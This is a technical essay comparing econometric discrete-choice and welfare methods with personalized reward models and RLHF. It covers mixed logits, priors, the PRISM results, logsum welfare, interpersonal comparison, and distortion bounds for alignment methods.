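Marketing researchers also estimate individual tastes, using hierarchical Bayes. They apply it in conjoint analysis, which surveys people's judgments of hypothetical products described by their features. In a 1999 article that Greene quotes, the marketing researchers Greg Allenby and Peter Rossi complained that economists treat differences between people as a statistical nuisance and often use methods that can't estimate individual tastes. Hierarchical Bayes also puts a prior on the mean and covariance of tastes. A computer then alternates between drawing each person's coefficients given the current mean and covariance, and drawing a new mean and covariance given everyone's coefficients.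 Averaging a person's draws gives an estimate of her tastes.

*On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths* (Huber and Train, 2000) compares the classical and hierarchical Bayes methods on the same 361 households. The two sets of individual estimates correlated at 0.975 or higher. One method predicted 71% of the households' last choices correctly and the other 72%, and they made the same prediction for more than 96% of households. The choice between them is therefore mostly practical. Hierarchical Bayes works better with many correlated coefficients, while the classical method makes it easier to try distributions other than the normal.

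### How much five choices reveal

Suppose tastes for length are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and an annotator compares answers that differ by one unit of length. Each comparison provides $p(1-p)$ units of information about her taste, where $p$ is the probability that she picks the longer answer. This is never more than 0.25. The prior is worth 1 unit, the inverse of its variance, so after $T$ comparisons

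$$\text{posterior variance} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1 + T/4}$$

The standard deviation starts at 1 and is still at least 0.67 after five comparisons (a variance of 0.44) and at least 0.30 after forty (a variance of 0.09).

With so few choices, the prior matters a lot. If the annotator picks the longer answer all five times, the estimate of her taste for length from her choices alone is infinite, because a larger coefficient always makes those choices more probable. Combining the choices with the prior gives an estimate of 1.24, with a standard deviation of 0.74.

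Predictions improve faster than one would expect from the variance, because predicting which answer she will pick requires only the sign of her taste. In this population, a pooled model would predict 50% of choices correctly. Predicting each person's later choices from the majority of their first five would raise that to 63%. Even knowing everyone's exact taste would raise it only to 68%, because the choices are noisy.

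Revelt and Train found similarly diminishing returns in a simulation with three options and two tastes that varied across people, each with a variance of 1. The average error in a person's estimated coefficient was 0.8 with no choices, 0.72 with one, 0.45 with ten and 0.25 with fifty.

### Personalized reward models as mixed logits

A personalized reward model scores answers differently for different users. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent each user by a hidden vector $u$, and the reward $r(x,y,u)$ depends on both the text and this vector. The log-likelihood of a choice is

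$$\log \int \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,u) - r(x,y_l,u)\big)\,p(u)\,du$$

This is a mixed logit with a neural network in place of the weighted sum of features. Instead of simulating the integral, variational preference learning (VPL) trains a second network, called an encoder. The encoder reads several comparisons by one user and outputs a normal distribution $q(u)$, which approximates the posterior. Training maximises

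$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,u) - r(x,y_l,u)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big)$$

which is never greater than the log-likelihood. The second term keeps the estimate for each user close to the prior $p(u)$ unless moving away improves the predictions enough.

Several later methods return to a weighted sum:

$$r_n(x,y) = \beta_n'\,\phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a short list of scores that a network learns from everyone's comparisons, and $\beta_n$ contains user $n$'s weights on those scores. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires the weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1. PReF, from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), allows any weights but penalises large ones. VRF, from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee,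 Kweon and colleagues, 2026), combines shared scores with an encoder like VPL's.

| Method | Coefficients | Features | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed logit | Taste coefficients | Recorded attributes | Mixing distribution estimated from everyone's choices |
| VPL | Hidden user vector | Learned; the network combines them with the vector | $p(u)$, imposed through the KL term |
| LoRe | Weights that sum to 1 | Learned scores | None beyond the restriction on the weights |
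| PReF | Weights of any size or sign | Learned scores | In effect, a normal distribution centred on zero |
| VRF | Weights computed from a distribution for each user | Learned scores | A mixture of normal distributions learned in training |

PAL, a 2024 method by Daiwei Chen and colleagues, looks different but fits the same scheme. In one version, each user has an ideal point $a_n$, and an answer's reward depends on how close its representation $f(y)$ is to that point. Expanding the squared distance gives

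$$-\|f(y)-a_n\|^2 = 2a_n'f(y) - \|f(y)\|^2 - \|a_n\|^2$$

The last term cancels in any comparison, leaving a logit with personal coefficients $2a_n$ on the learned features. The logit also includes the feature $\|f(y)\|^2$, which has the same negative coefficient for everyone.

Sharing a few scores avoids the millions of variances and covariances that an ordinary mixed logit would need for a reward model's features. In LoRe, Bose and colleagues start from 4,096 features but assume tastes vary in only a few directions, so a new user needs only a few weights. Economists make similar assumptions when they study purchases across many product categories. In *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation*, Schmidt (2026) found that a model with shared hidden factors predicted better as the number of categories grew, while a mixed logit did not.

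The priors are less satisfactory. LoRe fits a new user's weights to her own choices by maximum likelihood. If one of the shared scores favours her chosen answers by the widest margin every time, it gets all the weight, even after only two or three choices. PReF's penalty prevents such extreme estimates, but it pulls a new user's weights towards zero. Until she has made some choices, PReF therefore gives every answer the same reward, as if she were indifferent. An econometrician would start her weights at the population average, which is usually a much better guess.

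### Gains on simulated users

Poddar and colleagues made simulated users from a dataset that rates answers on several qualities. Each user cared about just one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and the encoder saw two to eight of that user's comparisons. With two types of user, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a pooled reward model. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The pooled model did poorly because the team had removed the pairs on which all users agreed. With only two types, the task also amounts to identifying a user's type, which takes far fewer choices than estimating a continuous taste.

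Bose and colleagues simulated users by giving them random weights on ten existing reward models. After nine comparisons by each new user, LoRe predicted 93.3% of choices when users were very diverse, compared with 86.4% for the pooled model. These users fit LoRe's assumption exactly, since their rewards are weighted sums of shared scores with weights that sum to 1. Even so, when Lee and colleagues repeated the test with a different underlying language model, LoRe got 88.6%, below the pooled model's 90.5% and VRF's 95.1%.

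### PRISM as panel data

PRISM is a harder test because its participants are real people. It contains 8,011 conversations, or about five per person. Many of each person's 28 or so comparisons come from the same conversation, so they reveal less about lasting tastes than separate ones would. Bose and colleagues used fewer than four comparisons per person to estimate tastes, and tested the estimates on the person's other conversations. Lee and colleagues later compared most of the same methods. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data:

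| Method | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 61.0% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | not tested | 61.6% |

In both studies, VPL did worse than a pooled model, which treats all users alike. LoRe beat the pooled model by ten points in the first study but fell half a point short of it in the second. The first study kept the features of an existing reward model fixed, while the second trained a smaller language model end to end for each method. This may explain LoRe's different results, but a gain that depends so much on the setup is weak evidence about how people's tastes differ. VRF's gain of 1.4 points over the pooled model seems a more realistic guide to the improvement possible from a handful of comparisons on PRISM.

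More data per person doesn't obviously lead to larger gains. Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on comparisons that 40 paid workers made between summaries, using 50 comparisons from each new worker. When the training data contained 100 comparisons from each of the other workers, LoRe beat the pooled model 66.2% to 60.0%. With 150, LoRe's lead shrank by more than half, to 66.7% against 64.3%. Part of its initial lead may therefore have come from using limited data efficiently rather than from adapting to individuals.

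The commuters in Hess and van Cranenburgh's study were much easier to predict from their past choices, and knowing three earlier trips made the next one clearly more predictable. But commuters face nearly the same choice every day. Someone who likes a blunt answer about politics may want a gentle one about a bereavement, so a choice in one PRISM conversation is less useful for predicting the next.

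PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, so no two of them judged the same pair of answers. A mixed logit with known features can handle this, but PReF has to learn the features at the same time, which requires several people's judgments of each pair. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate PRISM's participants and generate 50 judgments per prompt. After five choices from a user, personalized answers beat ordinary ones 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for answers based on participants' own written instructions. Since a language model also judged the answers, these results show how well PReF adapts to simulated participants.

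Community Alignment, the multilingual dataset used to test MixDPO, also records demographic information about its annotators. Imai and colleagues compared groups of annotators and found that, on both this dataset and PRISM, an ordinary DPO model tended to fit the choices of less common education groups worse. But people with the same education can have opposite tastes, which group averages hide.

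### A test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 comparisons determined the person's weights, and each of the last 15 paired a personalized answer with GPT-4o's default answer. The volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

This is a good result, especially since the shared scores came from simulated users. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of personalization. If most volunteers preferred more detail than GPT-4o gives by default, adding detail for everyone would also have won most comparisons. A better control would be an answer adapted to the average volunteer, or to a different volunteer chosen at random.

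### Asking better questions

Fifteen answers go further if the questions are well chosen. PReF keeps track of the information it has about a user's weights:

$$H = \sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\,x_t x_t' + cI$$

where $x_t$ is the difference in shared scores between the two answers in question $t$, $p_t$ is the estimated probability that she prefers the first, $c$ is the strength of the penalty and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the earlier calculation extended to several tastes, with the penalty in the role of the prior. PReF then looks for the direction in which $H$ contains the least information, and has a language model write two answers that differ in that direction. For example, if a user's choices have revealed her taste for formality but not for length, the next pair will differ mainly in length.

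In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. Poddar and colleagues use a similar idea, and in simulated robotics tasks their method needed half as many questions as random selection.

Grouping similar users can also help when data is scarce. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* reports that, when feedback was sparse and noisy, simulated robots trained for clusters of users did better than those trained for each user separately. With five choices per person, an individual estimate may be less accurate than the cluster's, even though the cluster's is slightly wrong for everyone in it.

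### Uncertainty about a person

Econometricians report how uncertain their estimates are. Revelt and Train account for uncertainty from both the limited number of choices each household made and the sampling error in the mixing distribution. LoRe and PAL give only a single estimate for each user. PReF calculates the uncertainty in its estimate for a user to choose questions. VPL and VRF estimate a distribution for each user, but like PReF they treat the learned features as if they were known exactly.

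Even methods that estimate a distribution don't always use it. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the variance to zero when it evaluates VPL, so each user's vector is the mean. This may not hurt accuracy. When Revelt and Train used only each household's average tastes, the chosen suppliers got a slightly higher probability than when they used the whole distribution. But using only the mean treats an estimate based on three comparisons as no less certain than one based on three hundred. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this by reducing the user vector's influence on the reward when the evidence about the user is weak.

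VRF goes furthest towards the econometric approach. Its encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution and combines them by adding up their precisions (the inverses of their variances), so a user's estimate becomes more certain with every choice. It also makes less confident predictions when the shared scores disagree about a pair:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

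where $m$ is the average difference in score, using the user's weights, and $v$ is the variance of that difference across the shared scores. But $v$ doesn't measure uncertainty about the user. Someone who has shown over hundreds of choices that she values warmth and brevity equally will still have a high $v$ whenever a warm answer competes with a brief one.

The adjustment makes the probabilities more accurate. On PRISM, the average loss per comparison was 0.686 for the pooled model and 0.635 for VRF, while guessing 50% every time would give 0.693. The pooled model picked the right answer 60% of the time, but its loss was hardly better than guessing because its probabilities were too extreme. Some of VRF's gain has nothing to do with personalization, since the pooled model's loss would have been 0.673 if it had assigned a 60% probability to each answer it favoured.

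VRF is also fast, computing a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds once it has processed the text, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights by optimization. For a million users, that means about ten minutes instead of roughly a day or more. Schmidt found a similar trade-off in demand estimation, where variational inference, which VPL and VRF also use, was much faster than drawing from the exact posterior and only slightly less accurate.

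### Checking the prior

With so few choices per person, a wrong prior can distort every individual estimate. Revelt and Train describe a way to detect this. If the model is correct, averaging the posteriors of everyone in the sample should reproduce the mixing distribution. A clear difference means something is wrong, such as an incorrect assumption about the distribution's shape, too few random draws or too small a sample.

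They found such a difference in their data. Nobody should prefer the survey's time-of-day and seasonal rates to free electricity, but three of their four models used distributions that allowed this. In those models, the average of the household estimates moved away from the assumed distribution and towards the results of the fourth model, which used a lognormal distribution and fitted best. The difference appeared only when they allowed for sampling error in the mixing distribution, and they couldn't explain why.

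Engineers could do the same with VPL by averaging the encoder's distributions over all users and comparing the result with $p(u)$. If users fall into two camps and the prior has a single peak in the middle, the average will have two peaks. The shape of the prior seems to matter in practice. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's learned mixture with a single standard normal distribution, accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 60.2%, almost the same as the pooled model's.

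## What a reward says about welfare

Economists often estimate tastes in order to judge a policy, such as whether a new bus line is worth its cost. A logit makes this easy. If a person takes whichever option has the highest utility, noise included, her expected utility is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j (V_j+\varepsilon_j)\big] = \log\sum_j e^{V_j} + 0.577$$

The first term on the right is the logsum. The second is a constant that comes from the Gumbel distribution and cancels when we compare two policies. To express a gain in money, economists divide it by the marginal utility of income, $\alpha$, which is the utility of one more dollar:

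$$\text{gain in dollars} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\log\sum_{\text{after}} e^{V_j} - \log\sum_{\text{before}} e^{V_j}\Big]$$

The change in consumer surplus is the sum of money that would benefit a person as much as a policy does. Rosen and Small (1981), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, extended the standard tools of welfare economics to discrete choices. They concentrated on the harm done by taxes and the value of quality improvements, and applied their results to the logit and probit models.

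Suppose a commuter has two options with utilities of 1 and 0, and each dollar of cost lowers utility by 0.1. The logsum is 1.31. A third option with a utility of 0.5 raises it to 1.68, and the gain of 0.367 is worth $3.67. The new option is worse on average than the best existing one, but 31% of commuters would choose it for reasons the analyst doesn't see.

The formula agrees with the older method of measuring the area under a demand curve. Suppose that, instead of adding an option, the agency cuts the price of the better one by $5. The share of commuters who choose it rises from 73% to 82%. The average gain should therefore be between 73% and 82% of $5, and the logsum gives $3.88.

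The logsum also has the logit's problem with near-duplicates. If the third option is an exact copy of the best one, adding it is worth $5.49 under the formula, more than adding the option that offers something new. The entire gain comes from giving the copy its own noise draw. In a nested logit where the two copies' noise terms have a correlation of 0.99, the gain falls to $0.51.

### Willingness to pay

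Economists also put a price on single features, as with the commuter who would pay $12 to save an hour. Her willingness to pay is the ratio of two coefficients, and an analyst can write the model in either of two ways:

$$V = -\alpha\,\text{cost} - \beta_{\text{time}}\,\text{time} \qquad\text{or}\qquad V = -\alpha\,(\text{cost} + w\,\text{time})$$

In the first, the analyst estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{time}}$ (written here as positive numbers) and divides one by the other. In the second, she estimates the willingness to pay, $w$, directly. Economists call these "preference space" and "willingness-to-pay space". *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) shows that they are the same model whenever they imply the same effect of every feature on every person's utility, although many economists have presented them as rivals, one of which fits better. If tastes don't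 vary, the fit, the estimates and the standard errors are identical. The same is true of a latent class model in which every class has its own coefficients and no class ignores cost.

The two versions differ when tastes vary continuously and the analyst assumes that the coefficients are independent. If $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{time}}$ are independent, people who mind cost more will pay less to save time, whereas if $\alpha$ and $w$ are independent, they also mind travel time more. A better fit in one "space" therefore shows only which of these assumptions suits the data better. The two versions are equivalent again if the coefficients are lognormal and their correlations are unrestricted.

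Both versions need care when utility is not linear in cost. Suppose utility depends on the logarithm of cost, so an extra pound matters less on an expensive trip. In Hess's example of a £10 trip where a minute is worth 20p, thirty minutes are worth £8.20, not the £6 you would get by multiplying 20p by thirty. The usual logsum formula also fails, because it divides by a single marginal utility of income, which here varies with cost.

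Because noise cancels out of ratios, economists can compare what two people would pay without knowing how noisy either person's choices are.

### Rewards without a price

The answers that annotators compare have no prices, so a reward model has no cost coefficient that could be used to convert its scores into money. The scores stay in units set by the noise in annotators' choices.

Differences in noise scale matter when engineers estimate a reward function for each user and then average them. Suppose one user values answer A over B by 1 unit and has a noise scale of 0.5, so her fitted reward difference is 2. Another user values B over A by 1.5 units and has a noise scale of 1, so her fitted difference is 1.5 in the other direction. Average utility favours B by 0.25, but the average fitted reward favours A by 0.25 because the first user chooses more consistently.

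A pooled reward model ranks responses by average win rate, not average reward. This limits the influence of consistent annotators, but also of people who care a great deal.

Engineers could create a price by asking annotators to choose between a better answer and a worse one that comes with 50 cents, then estimating a coefficient on money from those choices. Any feature that everyone dislikes can also replace money, as Hess notes of travel time. Scale AI's leaderboard already adjusts for how long answers take to load, so it could in principle express an answer's quality in seconds of waiting. But a second matters more to someone in a hurry, and the value of money also varies from person to person.

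### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The usual argument for maximising average utility comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences among gambles and society's preferences all obey the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on this theorem to justify adding up users' utilities.

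The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling one person's utilities and halving her weight leaves the sum unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone sets a common unit. Choices can't determine that unit, because each person's choices are the same whatever unit we use for her utility.

Harsanyi's utilities also measure something different from a logit's. In his theorem, an answer is halfway between two others if a person is indifferent between getting it for certain and a coin flip between the other two. In a logit, it is halfway if she chooses it over the worse answer as often as she chooses the better answer over it. A cautious person could meet the logit's condition and still prefer the middle answer to the coin flip.

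The simplest way to get a common unit is to assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Another way is to rescale each user's utilities so that her favourite answer is worth 1 and her least favourite 0. That rule gives someone who hardly cares about the difference between two answers as much weight as someone whose health depends on it.

Halpern and colleagues discuss a different objective, Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. If one answer gives two people a utility of 2 each, and another gives the first person 3 and the second person 1, the sums are equal but the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare favours the more even outcome. It also doesn't need a common unit, since doubling one person's utilities doubles both products. But it needs a zero point for each person, which comparisons don't determine either. Adding 5 to both of the second person's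 utilities changes the products to 14 and 18, which reverses the ranking. A sum doesn't need a zero point, because adding a constant to one person's utilities raises the total for every answer equally.

A rule that responds to strength of feeling also gives people a reason to exaggerate. A user who knew that engineers averaged fitted rewards could gain influence by choosing the same option every time a comparison was repeated. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that remove this incentive. One of these rules counts only which option each person favours on each question, so it discards the information about intensity that average utility requires.

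### Why dollars don't settle it

Money is a common unit for comparing people's preferences, but a dollar matters more to the poor. Suppose a user who earns $20,000 a year would pay $2 to get answer A instead of B, and a user who earns $200,000 would pay $10 to get B instead of A. In dollars, the preference for B is larger by $8. If the marginal utility of income is inversely proportional to income, a common assumption, each of the first user's dollars counts for ten times as much. Her $2 then outweighs the other user's $10 by two to one.

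Choice data alone can show how willingness to pay rises with income, but not why. In Hess's preferred specification, income changes the marginal utility of income but not the utility of time. He compares it with a model in which income changes the utility of everything except cost, including time. Both models give the same formula for willingness to pay, and the data can distinguish them only if we assume the noise is equally large for rich and poor. Without that assumption, a rich commuter who pays twice as much as a poor one to save an hour may care half as much about each dollar or twice as much about the hour. Only the first explanation is a reason to give her dollars less weight when measuring welfare.

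An agency that weights dollars by income must decide how fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises. People's choices about insurance and gambling help somewhat, by showing how much less a person would value a dollar if she were richer. Using that estimate to compare a richer person with a poorer one assumes that the two would benefit equally from equal incomes. Many people would accept this ethical judgment, but no set of choices could confirm it.

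### The logsum inside RLHF

Training with a KL penalty has its own logsum. Zeng and colleagues give the formula for the language model that solves the penalised problem exactly. Taking logarithms of that formula gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda} - \log Z(x), \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

Now multiply by $\lambda$ and average over the answers that $\pi^*$ writes. The left side becomes the KL penalty and the right side becomes the average reward minus $\lambda\log Z(x)$. Rearranging gives the highest value that the training objective can reach:

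$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

In the earlier example, three answers have scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0, and the starting model writes them equally often. With $\lambda = 1$, the best attainable value is 0.66. The average score was 0.53 before training, so the net gain is 0.13. The average score rises by 0.25, but the penalty cancels half of that. A very large $\lambda$ brings the net gain close to zero, and a very small one brings the best attainable value close to 1.2, the score of the best answer.

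Engineers can use this number to predict, before any reinforcement learning, how much a given reward model could improve a given starting model. They only need to sample answers from the starting model and average $e^{r/\lambda}$, although a small $\lambda$ makes the average depend on a few rare answers. The gain over the starting model's average reward doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's rewards, because adding a constant to all of them raises both values equally.

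Duplicate answers distort this value less than they distort the economist's logsum. If the starting model splits its probability for the best answer between two phrasings, the value stays at 0.66. It rises only if the second phrasing makes the model more likely to give that answer.

But the number isn't consumer surplus, even in units of noise, because the economist's logsum applies to people who see all the options and pick for themselves. If users saw the three answers and each picked her favourite, their average utility would be the logsum, 1.76. If a trained language model wrote the answers in the same proportions, but without matching them to users' preferences, the average would be 0.79. (Both figures leave out the constant of 0.577.) The difference of 0.97 is the benefit of giving each user the answer she prefers. A chatbot that offered a choice of answers could provide some of that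 benefit, though users would have to read more.

The KL penalty represents the engineers' distrust of the reward model on unfamiliar texts, not a loss that anyone experiences. That distrust can be justified. Suppose A's score of 1.2 is a mistake and its true utility is 0. Training still raises the objective by 0.13, but the average utility of the output falls from 0.13 to 0.10. In general, a small amount of training raises welfare only if the fitted reward and true utility are positively correlated across the starting model's answers.

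Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, similarly finds that RLHF improves welfare when its objective is stable and matches true quality, but can amplify errors when the learned reward doesn't match it. He adds that even with an accurate reward, training concentrates the language model on one fixed weighting of goals, so it serves other weightings less well. He argues for keeping the model general and applying preferences afterwards if users' goals differ or are likely to change.

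### How much welfare can comparisons lose?

Computer scientists who study voting have taken another approach. They accept that comparisons don't reveal average utility and calculate how bad the consequences could be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define the distortion of a training method as the largest possible value, over all populations, of

$$\frac{\text{highest average utility that any allowed model could reach}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}}$$

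A model is allowed if it stays within a given KL distance of the starting model. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method can lose half the attainable welfare.

Each person's utility for each answer lies between 0 and 1, and she chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa[u(a)-u(b)])$. Here $\kappa$, written β in the paper, measures how consistently people choose and is the same for everyone. This is the equal-noise assumption again, so the theory takes for granted that utilities can be compared between people.

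If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible answers. The table shows this limit together with Gölz and colleagues' upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit, which is its square:

| $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
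|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently, because consistent choices reveal less about strength of preference.

The proof of the limit uses a population in which either answer in a comparison is equally likely to win. Let $\kappa = 5$, and suppose 20% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and all other answers at 0.1. The first group almost always chooses A. The second group usually rejects it, but less consistently, because it only slightly prefers the others. Overall, A wins 50% of its comparisons, as does every other answer. A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but a method that uses only these comparisons can do no better than pick an answer at random, so it will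 rarely pick A when there are many answers.

One method achieves the best possible guarantee. It is Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for the maximal lottery among the allowed models. The argument is short. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$2\sigma(\kappa(u-v)) - 1 \;\le\; 2\kappa\left(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12}{\kappa}$$

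Here $\tfrac14$ is the slope of the logistic curve at its centre, and $\ell$ is its average slope from 0 to $\kappa$. Let $u$ be a person's utility from an answer by the trained model and $v$ her utility from an answer by the allowed model with the highest average utility. No allowed model beats the trained one on average, so the average of the left side is at least zero. Averaging the right side then shows that the highest average utility is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the trained model's. For $\kappa = 5$ this factor is 2.53, as in the table.

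RLHF can do far worse once there is a KL limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$, using an example with three answers. With $\kappa = 10$, suppose nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while 2 people in 10,000 value B at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all comparisons are against C. A and B both nearly always lose to C, but the few people who value B choose it so reliably that B wins slightly more often than A. The reward model therefore scores B above A. If the starting model almost never writes C and the KL limit prevents it from learning to, RLHF trains it to write B, whose average utility is 500 times lower than A's.

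This result requires unusual comparison data, in which C appears about 21,000 times as often as A or B even though the starting model almost never writes it. Engineers usually compare answers from the starting model or a similar one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers are drawn from the starting model itself, and the exponential bound may not apply then. Their warning is more relevant to leaderboards such as Arena, which deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

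Distortion also depends on where the zero of utility is set, because it is a ratio. In the coin-flip example, the best answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, a ratio of 2.5. If every user got one extra unit of utility from receiving any answer at all, the averages would be 1.20 and 1.08, and the ratio would fall to 1.11. The loss from picking the wrong answer would still be 0.12 per person. A distortion of 2.5 can therefore correspond to a large or a small loss in welfare.

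### Guarantees for groups

A chatbot that has information about its users can tailor its answers to them. Suppose half of users value answer A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Any policy that ignores this difference gives an average utility of 0.5, but a chatbot that can distinguish the two groups can give every user a utility of 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to such cases. If groups don't overlap, engineers can train for each one separately. But a user may be a nurse, a parent and a Spanish speaker, and ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, most with very little data. The paper's algorithm learns one policy for all the groups from a single comparison per user. With enough data, it achieves the best possible worst-case distortion in every group at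 once. The number of groups hardly affects how much data it needs, but covering a group that makes up 1% of users takes ten times as many total comparisons as covering one that makes up 10%.

The guarantee is stronger when a group's members mostly agree. Suppose the best single policy for a group gives its members, on average, 0.05 less utility than their individual favourites would. With $\kappa = 5$ and plenty of data, the algorithm loses at most 0.08 compared with that policy, whereas the general guarantee allows a loss of 60% of the group's welfare.

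Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both are small, which suggests that worst cases like the coin-flip example may be uncommon, though four coffees are a much simpler set of options than the possible answers to a prompt. The test also treats one person's rating of 8 as equal to another's.

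### Is a choice evidence of welfare?

Everything so far assumes that people choose what is good for them, apart from noise. In a 2009 article, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel pointed out that people's choices often depend on conditions that don't affect their welfare, such as the order of the options or which one is the default. They proposed treating one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. An analyst may also discard choices that rest on a clear misunderstanding, such as when an American in London looks the wrong way for traffic and steps in front of a bus.

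Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti replied that such a cautious rule often leaves options unranked, and that to learn more, analysts need a model of how people make mistakes. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had earlier defended the traditional view, in which welfare is just the economist's summary of what people choose. On that view, calling a choice a mistake brings in a standard from outside economics.

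The first reply is persuasive for annotators. In a logit, every answer has some chance of winning, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule, taken literally, would never rank any two answers. A workable version might rank one answer above another only if it wins a majority of comparisons under every condition. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time when A appears on the left and 45% of the time when it appears on the right. This version would leave the two unranked, whereas a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons in each position would favour A.

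Modeling the noise as mistakes can also turn an estimated welfare gain into a loss. The logsum assumes that the noise consists of real benefits that the analyst can't see. In the example that opened this section, it counts adding the option with a utility of 0.5 as a gain of $3.67 for the commuter. If the noise consists of mistakes, people get only the systematic utility of what they pick. Adding the option then makes the commuter worse off by $0.71, because she sometimes picks it by mistake instead of the best option. The choice probabilities are the same under both interpretations.

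Engineers can detect some mistakes in annotators' choices. An annotator may prefer a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, then change her mind once she learns of the error. Engineers could measure how often this happens by having annotators repeat a sample of comparisons after checking the facts. They could then give more weight to informed choices without claiming to know annotators' tastes better than the annotators do. This works less well for advice on a career or a divorce, where the person may not learn for years which answer was better for her.
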